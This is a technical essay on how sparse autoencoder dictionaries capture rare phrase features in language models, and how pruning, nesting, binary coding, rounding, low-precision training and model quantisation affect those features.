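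Phrase features belong in that tail. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million and raises the probability of the correct next word from 3% to 96%. It lowers the loss by 5 bits on that token, but by only 0.000005 bits per token on average. Losing a thousand such features would raise the average loss by only 0.005 bits per token, although the dictionary would no longer cover a thousand memorised phrases. Base64, by contrast, is common enough to have its own feature even in the 512-feature dictionary.

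### Cutting down a trained dictionary

The simplest way to get a smaller dictionary is to delete features from a larger one. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on TopK SAEs with up to 65,536 features, trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the features by importance and kept only the highest-ranked ones. Ranking by mean squared activation gave better reconstructions than ranking by firing rate.

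Mean squared activation depends on how often a feature fires and how strongly. A phrase feature that fires on one token in a million with strength 10 scores 0.0001. A broad feature that fires on one token in a thousand with strength 1 scores 0.001, so it ranks higher.

Firing rates were roughly proportional to 1/rank over most of the ranking and fell faster at the end. If the 1/rank rule held exactly in a dictionary of 65,536 features, the top quarter would account for 88% of all firings. Deleting the other 49,152 features would remove only 12% of firings, but probably most of the phrase features.

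Cutting a dictionary to a given size worked about as well as training one at that size, though removing a larger share of the features was less efficient. A 65,536-feature dictionary cut to 16,384 features performed better than one trained with 16,384, but worse than a 32,768-feature dictionary cut to the same size. Peter and Søgaard attribute the larger cut's lower efficiency to feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a broad one, because a large cut keeps only some of those narrower features.

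Cutting features from a large dictionary could be worse for a phrase than training a small dictionary from the start. A small dictionary might have one feature that fires on every occurrence of "clause". In a large one, that feature may have split into versions for different contexts. If the cut keeps only the versions for grammar and for contracts in general, there may be no feature left that fires on "clause" after "grey lantern".

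The experiment was very unlikely to detect such a loss. A phrase that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 50 times in the 50 million training tokens, but would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the 100,000-token test set.

### Nesting small dictionaries inside large ones

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, learns its features in an order that allows for later cuts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained it with the loss

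L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, and L_aux is an extra term that reduces the number of dead features. In the main experiment, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each of the first 2,048 features contributes to all five reconstructions, while each of the last 34,816 contributes to only one. This arrangement favours widely useful features at the front. Consistent with this, the early groups fired more often than the later ones. A phrase feature is likely to end up in the last group, so shortening the dictionary would remove it first.

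The table compares this SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Both averaged 40 active features per token at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less accurately but avoids most of the feature absorption. Its features also share fewer components. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the ordinary SAE directions.

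Lower absorption should make removing features less damaging. In an ordinary dictionary, a general bridge feature may not fire on "Golden Gate Bridge" because the name has its own feature. If a researcher deletes the name's feature, the dictionary represents neither the name nor the fact that it refers to a bridge. In a Matryoshka SAE, the early features had to reconstruct the same text without the later ones, so the bridge feature should still fire after the deletion, and the dictionary would lose only which bridge it is. The absorption rates were measured on the first letters of single words, so this is only a prediction for names.

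Nesting small dictionaries inside a larger one has drawbacks. Bussmann and colleagues cut another Matryoshka SAE at five sizes and compared each part with a separately trained BatchTopK SAE, and the separate SAEs explained more variance. The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50% longer to train than a single ordinary SAE, although one run yields five dictionaries.

General features trade off against the performance of the full dictionary. When the researchers gave more weight to reconstructions that included more features, the model's predictions improved to about the level of BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. This weighting might help phrase features because it makes more of the loss depend on the last groups. The design is still used in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which trains SAEs whose last half of features takes part only in the full reconstruction.

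The evidence is mixed on whether the later features are easy to interpret. Peter and Søgaard found that Matryoshka SAEs gave better reconstructions than cut-down ordinary dictionaries at every size. But when a language model used written explanations to predict activations, the Matryoshka features scored lower than ordinary ones. Their average correlation fell from 0.74 for the innermost dictionary to 0.57 for the outermost. Bussmann and colleagues, who trained on ten times as many tokens, found little difference between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on a similar test. The extra training would matter most for rare features.

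### Counting the bits in a description

Neither reconstruction error nor sparsity shows how many features a dictionary should have. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors. The message contains one copy of the decoder and the feature activations for every vector. Among SAEs with equally good reconstructions, the best one needs the shortest message. For one token, the activations take at most about

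bits = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Each active feature takes B bits to record its strength and log₂ D bits to identify it among the dictionary's D features. The table gives the reported figures for GPT-2 small, with B = 7.

| Description of one activation vector | Numbers sent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| The vector itself | 768 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 13,993 |

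The last row is the extreme case of a dictionary of phrase features. It is as sparse as possible, so it would be chosen if sparsity were the only criterion. Its published length is too high because it multiplies two numbers that the formula adds, 1,999 bits to identify the text and 7 for the strength. The correct total is about 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is shorter than either figure, but less exact, since it explains only 93% of the variance.

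Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features that resembled whole digits from the training data, and denser ones had small fragments.

The same approach can indicate when a phrase deserves its own feature. Suppose features A and B are either on or off, and are on for shares p_A and p_B of the tokens. Sending them separately takes H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits per token, where

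H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the dictionary has a third feature for A and B together, the code has to distinguish A alone, B alone and both together. The table shows the result when A and B are each on for 1% of tokens.

| Share of tokens with both | Two separate features | With a combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (chance) | 0.1616 bits | 0.1617 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.1616 bits | 0.1596 bits |
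| 0.9% | 0.1616 bits | 0.0969 bits |

For rare features, a separate feature for their combination becomes worthwhile once the combination occurs about 2.7 times as often as it would by chance. The parts of a set phrase occur together far more often than that, so a criterion meant to prevent needless splitting would still favour many phrase features.

However, this count leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore them because their number is fixed, while the messages grow with the amount of text. They can matter for rare phrases. If each part occurs once in 10,000 tokens and the phrase once in a million, a combined feature saves 5.2 bits per occurrence. Its direction, with 768 numbers at 8 bits each, takes 6,144 bits. The phrase would need to occur about 1,200 times, in 1.2 billion tokens of text, for the feature to save as many bits as its direction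 takes up.

### Features that are only on or off

The formula also shows how many bits coarser activation values could save. In the digit experiment, using about 5 bits per activation left the error almost unchanged. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) allowed only the values 0 and 1. B is then zero, and the description of a GPT-2 vector would shrink from 1,405 bits to about 950 if 65 active features were still enough.

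The method first applies TopK, then replaces every remaining positive value with 1. This step has no useful gradient for training, so the weight updates use the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The experiments were mainly on transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and on SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model.

The binary versions damaged the model's predictions more than the ordinary ones did. The effect on interpretability depended on how Quirke and colleagues averaged the scores. When they weighted every feature equally, binary features were at least as easy to describe as ordinary ones. When they weighted features by firing rate, ordinary ones were slightly easier to describe.

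A few very active features explain much of the difference. In one layer, the most active binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues could not interpret such features. They suspect that these features carry information that weak activations previously carried.

Results on a classification test were also mixed. In the published scores, binary transcoders did better than ordinary ones in three of the four layers and worse in layer 0, both before and after further training. The researchers, however, report that the binary transcoders did worse until they had that training.

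Phrase features should lose less than most when their activations are made binary, because many of them are nearly binary already. Bricken and colleagues said this of the features in the licence chain. If a phrase feature fired with strengths of 9, 10 and 11 equally often, replacing them all with 10 would lose 0.7% of its squared activation. If a topic feature fired with strengths of 1, 5 and 12 equally often, replacing them all with their average of 6 would lose 36%. Both calculations assume that the length of the feature's direction can supply the fixed strength, as it can in these transcoders.

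False positives are a greater risk in a binary SAE than in an ordinary one. If "paper lantern clause" weakly activates the feature for "grey lantern clause", an ordinary SAE adds only a little of the wrong direction to its reconstruction, while a binary SAE adds the full amount unless training has raised the threshold enough to keep the feature off.

Quirke and colleagues did not separate phrase features from other features. One of their best binary features responds to forms of a single word, the verb "search". The equal-weight average is more relevant to phrase features, because in the other average a single feature that fires on half of all tokens counts as much as 50,000 features that each fire on one token in 100,000. But even the equal-weight average is weak evidence about the rarest phrases. The researchers wanted 40 examples to describe each feature and 50 to test it, from a sample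 of 10 million tokens, so a feature would have to fire about once per 110,000 tokens to supply them all.

### Directions calculated from a feature's number

Most of an SAE's memory goes to its templates and directions. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) calculate each direction from the feature's number instead of storing it. They write the number in binary and, for each entry of the direction, count the ones in a chosen set of the number's bits. The entry is 1/√d if the count is even and −1/√d if it is odd, where d is the number of entries.

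The table shows a small example with four entries, so 1/√d is ½. Feature 5 is 101 in binary and feature 6 is 110.

| Bits counted | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | −½ | −½ |
| Second | +½ | −½ |
| Third | −½ | +½ |
| All three | +½ | +½ |

The dot product of these two directions is zero, so they are at right angles. In a large dictionary, not every pair can be at right angles. Mack and colleagues choose the sets of bits so that no dot product exceeds 2/√d + 1/d in absolute value, where d is the number of entries in each vector. For d = 2,048, the limit is about 0.045.

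Storing a million such directions at 16 bits per number would take about 4.1 gigabytes, while the list of which bits to count takes about 5 kilobytes.

These directions cannot replace those of an existing SAE, because a trained model's features will not lie along them. Mack and colleagues instead build the dictionary into the language model and train the two together. Each MLP receives only the output of the active features, so the model has to use them. At 1.3 billion parameters, such a model needs 8 to 14 times as much training compute as an ordinary model to reach the same level of ability.

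In ordinary designs that divide features into groups, the processor fetches stored numbers even for a group it needs only once in a batch. Calculating the directions instead avoids this fetching, which helps with rare features, and Mack and colleagues expect many features to be that rare. Rare features can still die out, though. In early runs, up to 90% of features did, until the researchers began to standardise each feature's score before comparing it with the others.

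The limit on dot products also rules out groups of features with similar directions, such as the base64 features in the one-layer model. The model would need another way to represent what these features share, perhaps a separate general feature. Mack and colleagues report less absorption than in ordinary models with SAEs, but they have not looked at phrase features specifically.

### What rounding does to a stored direction

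In an ordinary SAE, split features can have very similar directions, so coarse rounding might seem likely to confuse them. A calculation illustrates why it usually should not. Suppose a direction has 768 entries that roughly follow a normal distribution, and the largest is 3.5 standard deviations from zero. A symmetric 4-bit grid has seven steps on each side of zero, so each step is half a standard deviation. Rounding errors then have a standard deviation of

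0.5 / √12 = 0.144

The rounded direction therefore differs from the original by about 14% of its length. At 8 bits, with 127 steps on each side of zero, the difference is 0.8%.

Two directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are √(2 − 2 × 0.99) = 0.141 apart, which is about the size of the total rounding error, 0.144. But the rounding error is spread over all 768 dimensions, and only a tiny part of it points towards the other feature. To end up closer to that feature, the direction would have to move 0.071 towards it, and rounding typically moves it only 0.144/√768, or 0.005, along that line.

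| Bits per entry | Total error | Typical movement towards the other feature | Standard deviations needed to pass halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.0003 | 246 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 0.0012 | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.0052 | 14 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.0122 | 6 |

After 4-bit rounding, one feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with its original and 0.98 with the other feature. The two features remain distinct after rounding because about 23% of their entries round to different values.

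This depends on the errors being random and evenly spread. If one entry were 20 standard deviations from zero, a 4-bit grid would need steps of almost three standard deviations to reach it. About 85% of the other entries would then round to zero.

Rounding the template could also change when a feature fires. In the "grey lantern clause" example, the phrase scores one point above the threshold. If traces of the three words make up a quarter of the squared length of the vector at "clause", 4-bit rounding typically changes the score by 0.06 points. If they make up 1%, the change is about 0.3 points, which could affect whether the feature fires in some cases where the score is close to the threshold.

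Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, rounded the activation vectors that an SAE reads but did not round the SAE's own parameters. A feature's score is the dot product of its template and the activation vector, so random errors of the same relative size in either should affect the score similarly, but an error in the template is the same at every token.

Yeung ran two tests on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. In one, he applied a frozen dictionary to the rounded vectors. In the other, he trained a new SAE on them and counted how many of the original features had a close match (correlation above 0.9).

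| Change to the vectors | Relative error | Frozen dictionary: average correlation | Retraining: features with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.02% | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| 8 bits, standardised | 0.55% | 0.999 | 53.8% |
| 4 bits, standardised | 10% | 0.985 | 37.7% |
| 4 bits, not standardised | 46% | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| None, but a new random seed | 0 | not applicable | 23.0% |

In the standardised versions, Yeung rescaled each position in the vector to a similar range before rounding and applied a fixed rotation. The errors were about 70% as large as in the calculation above, and the frozen dictionary worked almost normally. Without standardising, a few very large entries made the rounding grid coarse for all the others, and the features degraded badly.

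Retraining is a much more sensitive test. Changing one value in a million by the smallest possible amount reduced the share of close matches to 70.5%. Yeung therefore compares each result with the effect of a new random seed. Standardised 4-bit storage does less harm than changing the seed, which researchers choose arbitrarily for every training run. Reconstruction error hardly reflects these changes. The unexplained share of the variance was 13.55% with 16-bit vectors and 13.59% with standardised 4-bit ones.

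Two of Yeung's examples from the 4-bit test involve phrases. A feature for "if you want to" matched one in the new SAE with a correlation of 0.98. A feature for "rise of" and "increase of" matched only a coarser one that fired on "of" and "fall of", with a correlation of 0.47. New random seeds caused similar damage, so the second feature might have been lost even without rounding.

Yeung's percentages cover only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excludes about 60% of the dictionary. Among the features he counted, more common ones were more reproducible. With a new seed, 23% of all counted features had a close match, compared with 48% of those that fired on more than 2% of tokens. If this trend continues below the cut-off, most phrase features would be harder to recover after retraining, whether or not the vectors were rounded.

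## Training a dictionary with low-precision numbers

Training a dictionary in low precision rounds its numbers at every step, rather than once after training, so small errors can build up and small updates can disappear. The most detailed evidence comes from the study in which chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary of about a million features on one GPU. The study did not score phrase features separately, so any conclusions about them are inferences.

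### Weights, multiplications and optimiser state

Three parts of training can use fewer bits. The first is the weights, meaning the SAE's templates and directions. An SAE with 1,048,576 features has 4.83 billion weights if its activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma-2-2b.

The second is the matrix multiplications that encode and decode each batch and calculate how every weight should change. *Quantized Training* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes a method that rounds both matrices to 8 bits just before multiplying them. The stored weights can keep more bits. The "tensorwise" version uses one scale for a whole matrix, while the "rowwise" version uses one for each row, which handles outliers better.

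The third is the optimiser state. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, where a gradient g measures how the loss responds to a small change in one weight. The most common optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Apart from small corrections, Adam changes each weight by −η m/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. Averaging the gradient smooths the direction of change, and dividing by √v adjusts the size of the step. The Goodfire runs used β₁ = 0.9 for m and β₂ = 0.999 for v, so each new squared gradient was multiplied by only 0.001 before being added to v.

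At the same precision, these averages take up twice as much memory as the weights. *Pushing the Limits of Low-Bit Optimizers* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the averages account for nearly half of the memory in standard training of large language models. For the million-feature SAE, they need 36 GiB at 32 bits and about 9 GiB at 8 bits.

### How rounding can freeze a running average

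Suppose an 8-bit grid holds the whole numbers from 0 to 255, the running average v is at 100, and every new squared gradient is 200. The exact average rises by a thousandth of the difference, to 100.1. Rounding to the nearest value returns it to 100, and the same happens at every later step. Even the largest possible difference, 255, would move v by only 0.255, less than half a grid step.

Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down to a neighbouring value at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, it rounds 100.1 up to 101 with 10% probability and down to 100 with 90% probability.

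| Training steps | Exact average | Nearest rounding | Stochastic rounding (expected value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.1 | 100 | 100.1 |
| 693 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 2,303 | 190 | 100 | 190 |

The price is noise. After 693 steps, a single stochastically rounded average would typically be about five grid steps away from 150.

Xu and colleagues call the freezing "signal swamping" and calculate that it can affect every value on an evenly spaced 8-bit grid once β reaches about 0.999. Real optimisers often use unevenly spaced values and rescale the grid as the largest value changes, so the freezing is usually less complete than in the example. *Clean* (2026), which describes another memory-saving optimiser, reports the same problem with 8-bit state and also uses stochastic rounding to avoid it.

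Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BReD*, show why systematic errors do more harm than random ones. If e is the error in a stored average and ε is the new rounding error at each step, then

e_{t+1} = β e_t + ε_{t+1}

A constant error of b per step accumulates to b/(1 − β), which is 1,000 times b when β is 0.999. Independent random errors with standard deviation σ partly cancel, so their total reaches only about 22σ. When Zhan and colleagues trained a language model with 120 million parameters, copies of v that used nearest rounding drifted steadily, while copies that used stochastic rounding had an average error near zero. At lower precision, some of their runs failed even with stochastic rounding.

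### Eleven recipes and a benchmark that barely changes

The Goodfire study compared eleven combinations of precision, called recipes, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. The main SAEs were BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 features, about 100 of them active per token. Each was trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile in roughly 122,000 steps.

One test used a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier uses the one, two or five most helpful features for each task. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Storing the optimiser state in 8 bits lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen. Full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.0056 and 0.0040, so the benchmark could not distinguish 8-bit state from full precision. It did detect a loss with 4-bit state, of 0.0055 on Gemma and 0.0082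 on Qwen. A separate test of steering the model through SAE features found no reliable difference between 8-bit and full precision.

The other test measured reconstruction error on tokens at the start of a sequence, which the researchers had left out of the SAEs' training data. The table gives the error for Gemma relative to full precision.

| Numbers with fewer bits | Optimiser state | Relative error |
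|---|---|---|
| None | 32 bits | 1.00 |
| Weights (16 bits) | 32 bits | 0.99 |
| Multiplications (8 bits, three versions) | 16 bits or more | 0.98 to 1.05 |
| Weights (16 bits) | 16 bits | 1.22 |
| Weights (16 bits) | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| Weights (16 bits) | 8-bit integers | 23.5 |
| Weights (16 bits) | 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
| Multiplications (8 bits) | 8-bit integers | 30.9 |
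| Weights (16 bits) | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

The weights and the multiplications can therefore use lower precision with almost no harm to the results. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) supports this for the weights. Its SAEs for an earlier Gemma model did better with 16-bit weights and 32-bit offsets than with 32 bits for both.

Problems begin when the optimiser state is stored in fewer than 16 bits. The study opens by advising against reducing the optimiser state's precision at all, but its results support a narrower rule: use stochastic rounding for anything below 16 bits. The 16-bit result comes from a single training run, while the 8-bit and 4-bit results are averages of three runs.

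The reason stochastic rounding helped is less certain. The study used the software library torchao. The contributor who added its stochastic rounding option, gau-nernst, explains in *Add BF16 stochastic rounding option for optimizers* (2024) that the option applies only to 16-bit weights. These have about three decimal digits of precision, so nearest rounding discards any update smaller than about a thousandth of the weight. Goodfire describes the recipe as 8-bit state with stochastic rounding added, but doesn't specify which numbers were rounded this way. If the study used torchao's option, the improvement came from preserving small changes to the weights, and the running averages may have stayed partly frozen.

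### Why the benchmark misses the error

The two tests use different tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a 113-task test on the same Gemma layer, in which the classifier reads only the last token of each text. Such a test never scores the start of a sequence. It also covers little of the dictionary, because 113 tasks with five features each can use at most 565 of its 32,768 features (1.7%).

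Noise in the benchmark also hides small effects. Two runs of the same configuration differed by 0.0084, three times the drop measured with 8-bit state on Gemma. Twelve SAEs with 8-bit state but different sizes and amounts of training all scored between 0.775 and 0.792, even though each SAE's error on sequence-start tokens was anywhere from 8 to about 5,500 times its error on ordinary tokens.

Low precision did not cause all of that range. The set contained no full-precision SAEs for comparison, and the error on sequence-start tokens also grows with dictionary size at full precision. It was 2.8 times the ordinary error with 32,768 features and 17 times with 131,072. Narrow phrase features tend to appear only in large dictionaries, so a dictionary trained to find them is likely to reconstruct sequence-start tokens poorly at any precision.

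### Large activations rather than unfamiliar ones

These SAEs were not trained on tokens at the start of a sequence, whose activation vectors are on average about 14 times as long as those of ordinary tokens in Gemma and 55 times as long in Qwen. To separate the effect of size from that of novelty, chanind-goodfire included a control class that was also absent from training but had vectors about 22% shorter than normal. On that class, all eleven recipes had between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error.

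The other three classes had large activations, and SAEs trained with 8-bit state reconstructed all of them worse. The error was 23.5 times higher on Gemma's sequence-start tokens, 27.2 times higher on special tokens later in the text, and 5.6 times higher on Qwen's sequence-start tokens. Qwen had the largest activations but the smallest increase in error, so activation size seems to determine whether the failure occurs but not how severe it is. Four classes in two models are a small sample, but the control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that 8-bit training fails on anything the SAE has not seen.

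A possible reason can be illustrated with the feature for "grey lantern clause", which needs 5 points to fire. An unrelated vector that slightly matches the feature's template by accident might score only 0.5, but a vector 14 times as long in the same direction would score 7, and the feature would fire. Small errors in thousands of templates could therefore be harmless on ordinary tokens but switch on many wrong features when the input is very large. This would also explain why full-precision SAEs reconstruct such tokens less well than ordinary ones.

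Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the large activations to an early MLP that enormously amplifies vectors pointing in a particular direction. The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, so the attention layers transform it in the same way whatever follows, turning its vector towards that direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 98.4% of the vocabulary produced these large activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines can go through a similar process later in a text.

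Sun and colleagues also found that an extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation in a test model from 3,818 to 520. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), Gemma 2 models have such a step. This may be why Gemma's sequence-start vectors are less extreme than Qwen's.

How much the failure matters depends on which tokens the SAE is applied to. *Gemma Scope* leaves start, end and padding tokens out of its training data, as the Goodfire study did. Researchers who also skip those tokens in their analysis would rarely encounter the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the start and other special tokens when it trains SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 models. Nobody seems to have tested whether 8-bit state causes similar damage when the SAE is trained on those tokens.

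### Thresholds that hardly move

Low-precision training can also change the sparsity of SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each feature, as JumpReLU does. With the same data and settings, the final L0 was 17 at full precision, 70 with 8-bit optimiser state, and 86 when the researchers added stochastic rounding. The target was 100, so the full-precision run missed it by the most. Still, a change meant only to save memory made the dictionary up to five times less sparse, and the training loss did not reveal it.

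The researchers traced this to the optimiser state for the thresholds. A threshold moved by 1.04 times the learning rate per step with full-precision state and 0.078 times with 8-bit state, about 13 times less. In a shorter run, L0 was 27 when only the thresholds had full-precision state, compared with 20 at full precision and 331 when all the state was 8-bit. These diagnostic results come from one seed.

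A threshold that rises too slowly could turn a phrase feature into a single-token feature. Suppose the threshold for "grey lantern clause" starts at 0.1 and should rise to 5. If it rose 13 times more slowly, it would reach only about 0.5 in the same time. The word "clause" alone scores 2, so the feature would fire on every "clause". Training might compensate by changing the template. The study does not report whether features became less specific in this way.

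### A million features on one GPU

For a dictionary of 262,144 features, using 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimiser state instead of full precision reduced training memory from 49.6 GiB to 22.5 GiB and the time per step by 29%.

Larger dictionaries required a second way to save memory. Training normally keeps the SAE's intermediate results in memory until the gradients have been calculated. The researchers instead recalculated them in blocks of 65,536 features, which roughly halved memory use but made each step 31% to 39% slower. With this method, dictionaries of up to 524,288 features fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU at full precision, and up to 1,048,576 at low precision.

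| Optimiser state at 1,048,576 features | Peak memory |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, with or without stochastic rounding | 45.5 GiB |
| 16 bits | 54.4 GiB |
| 4-bit integers | 77.3 GiB |
| Full precision throughout | does not fit |

The 4-bit version needs the most memory because the library temporarily expands both averages to 32 bits during each update. Stochastic rounding takes no extra memory and makes each step 1.6% slower. The study recommends 8-bit state with stochastic rounding, and full-precision state for any learned thresholds. Judging from the figures, 16-bit state would probably fit on the same GPU, with less risk to unusual tokens.

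The million-feature run lasted only 200 steps, or about 819,000 tokens, and the researchers measured quality only for dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. The run shows that training fits in memory, but it doesn't show whether the resulting dictionary is good. A phrase that occurs once per million tokens would have only a 56% chance of appearing in those 200 steps. *Gemma Scope* used 16 billion tokens for its million-feature SAEs. Training on that many tokens at the speed of the Goodfire run would take 35 days on one GPU.

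### Phrase features and the missing test

Most tokens in a phrase have activation vectors of ordinary size, so the 23-fold error does not apply to them. The control class suggests that they would avoid such an error even if the phrase were missing from the training data. A few phrases may be exceptions. In a model that adds no start marker, the first word of a text can become a spike, and so might the full stop at the end of "U.S. Pat. No."

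Repetitive encoded strings are a more likely exception. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) showed that if a text opens with one token repeated many times, every copy can have the huge activations typical of a first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) found that long runs of one token inside a text can produce activations of similar size. Base64 turns a long run of zero bytes into a run of the letter A, and deeply indented code can produce repeats of "ICAgICAg". Features for such strings might therefore suffer from 8-bit training, although nobody has measured this.

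Reconstruction of ordinary tokens also got slightly worse. The SAEs with 8-bit state explained 80.6% of the variance on the kind of text they trained on, compared with 81.5% at full precision. This gap is small, but it is much larger than the difference between two runs of the same configuration, which was about 0.01 percentage points. The extra error could be spread evenly over all tokens or concentrated on features that the SAE had few chances to learn.

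Rounding poses a particular risk to rare features. A phrase that occurs once per million tokens appears in about one training step out of 244. Between occurrences, the exact value of v for its feature would fall by about 22%. On the simple grid described above, nearest rounding would keep v at its old value, making the next update about 12% too small. Rescaling the grid could reduce this error, but measuring what remains would require a test on rare features.

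Such a test would start with several SAEs trained at full precision and several with 8-bit state, with and without stochastic rounding. Researchers would pick phrase features from one full-precision SAE, along with single-token features that fire equally often. In every other SAE, they would find the feature whose activations on the same tokens correlate best with each of these. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* applies the same measure to quantised language models. The other full-precision SAEs would serve as a baseline, because changing the random seed alone changes many features, as Yeung found with GPT-2 small.

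The researchers would also check how often each matched feature fires on its phrase and on near misses such as "paper lantern clause". If 8-bit training damaged rare phrase features and equally rare single-token features to the same extent, rarity would be the likely cause. If it damaged the phrase features more, the more likely cause would be the narrow margin between a phrase and its near misses.

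## Reading a quantised model with an unchanged dictionary

Researchers usually look for features in a full-precision model, but people often use a quantised copy. If a phrase feature stops firing in the copy, a monitor that relies on it will miss the phrase. Testing for this requires freezing the SAE and quantising the language model's weights, which is the reverse of the low-precision training that Goodfire studied.

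Evan Duan ran such a test in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, using public dictionaries for layer 4 of Pythia-70M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

### Rounding the weights and scoring the features

Duan rounded the weights of the attention layers and MLPs to between 8 and 4 bits and left the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the SAE alone. Each output channel, meaning the set of weights that together produce one output number, has its own step size s:

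s = max |W| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Ŵ = s × clip(round(W / s))

Here b is the number of bits, and clip keeps the result within the range of the grid. Suppose the largest weight in a channel is 0.62. At 6 bits the grid has 31 steps on the positive side, so each step is 0.02 and a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. At 4 bits the grid has only 7 positive steps of about 0.089, so the same weight becomes 0.177 and any weight smaller than 0.044 in magnitude becomes zero.

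Duan then ran the original and the rounded model on the same Wikipedia text. If a feature has activation x_t at token t in the original model and y_t in the rounded one, its score is the correlation between the two:

c = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_t − x̄)² × Σ (y_t − ȳ)² )

A feature counts as surviving if c is above 0.9, degraded if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if c is below 0.5. As a check, Duan compared the original model with itself, and every feature scored 1.

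A rare phrase feature that always fires at the same strength drops to 0.9 if it misses 19 of every 100 occurrences of its phrase, or if it fires on all 100 but also fires falsely about 24 times. It drops to 0.5 if it misses 75 of every 100.

A uniform change in strength does not affect the correlation, however. The invented contract term "grey lantern clause" scores 6 against a threshold of 5, so the feature fires with strength 1. If rounding lowered the score to 5.4 every time, the strength would fall to 0.4, but the correlation would still be 1.

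### How many features survive

The table gives the share of active features in each band for Gemma, and the share that survived in Pythia.

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

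The decline is gradual, and down to 6 bits rounding mostly degrades features without destroying them. The drop to 51.3% exaggerates the damage because the median correlation in Gemma at 6 bits was 0.903, almost exactly at the survival threshold. In Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features would survive with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with a threshold of 0.95.

The choice of layer matters even more. Duan repeated the Pythia test at layer 2 with the same language model and rounding. There, 99.95% of the features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits, compared with 62.4% and 38.0% at layer 4. Much of the difference may come from rounding errors, which have built up over more layers by layer 4, although each layer also has its own dictionary. A survival rate therefore applies only to the layer and dictionary tested.

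Duan's rounding method is also the simplest available. Widely used methods such as GPTQ choose the rounded weights more carefully. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that 4-bit GPTQ raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B-Base by about 2%, from 19.9 to 20.3, while Duan's 4-bit rounding raised Gemma's by 46%. The models differ, but a carefully quantised 4-bit model would probably keep far more than 12% of its features.

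### Perplexity improves while features degrade

Duan's main finding is that rounding Gemma to 7 bits lowered its perplexity by 5.65%, meaning that it predicted the text better than the original, but degraded 18.7% of its active features. Someone who checked only perplexity would miss this degradation.

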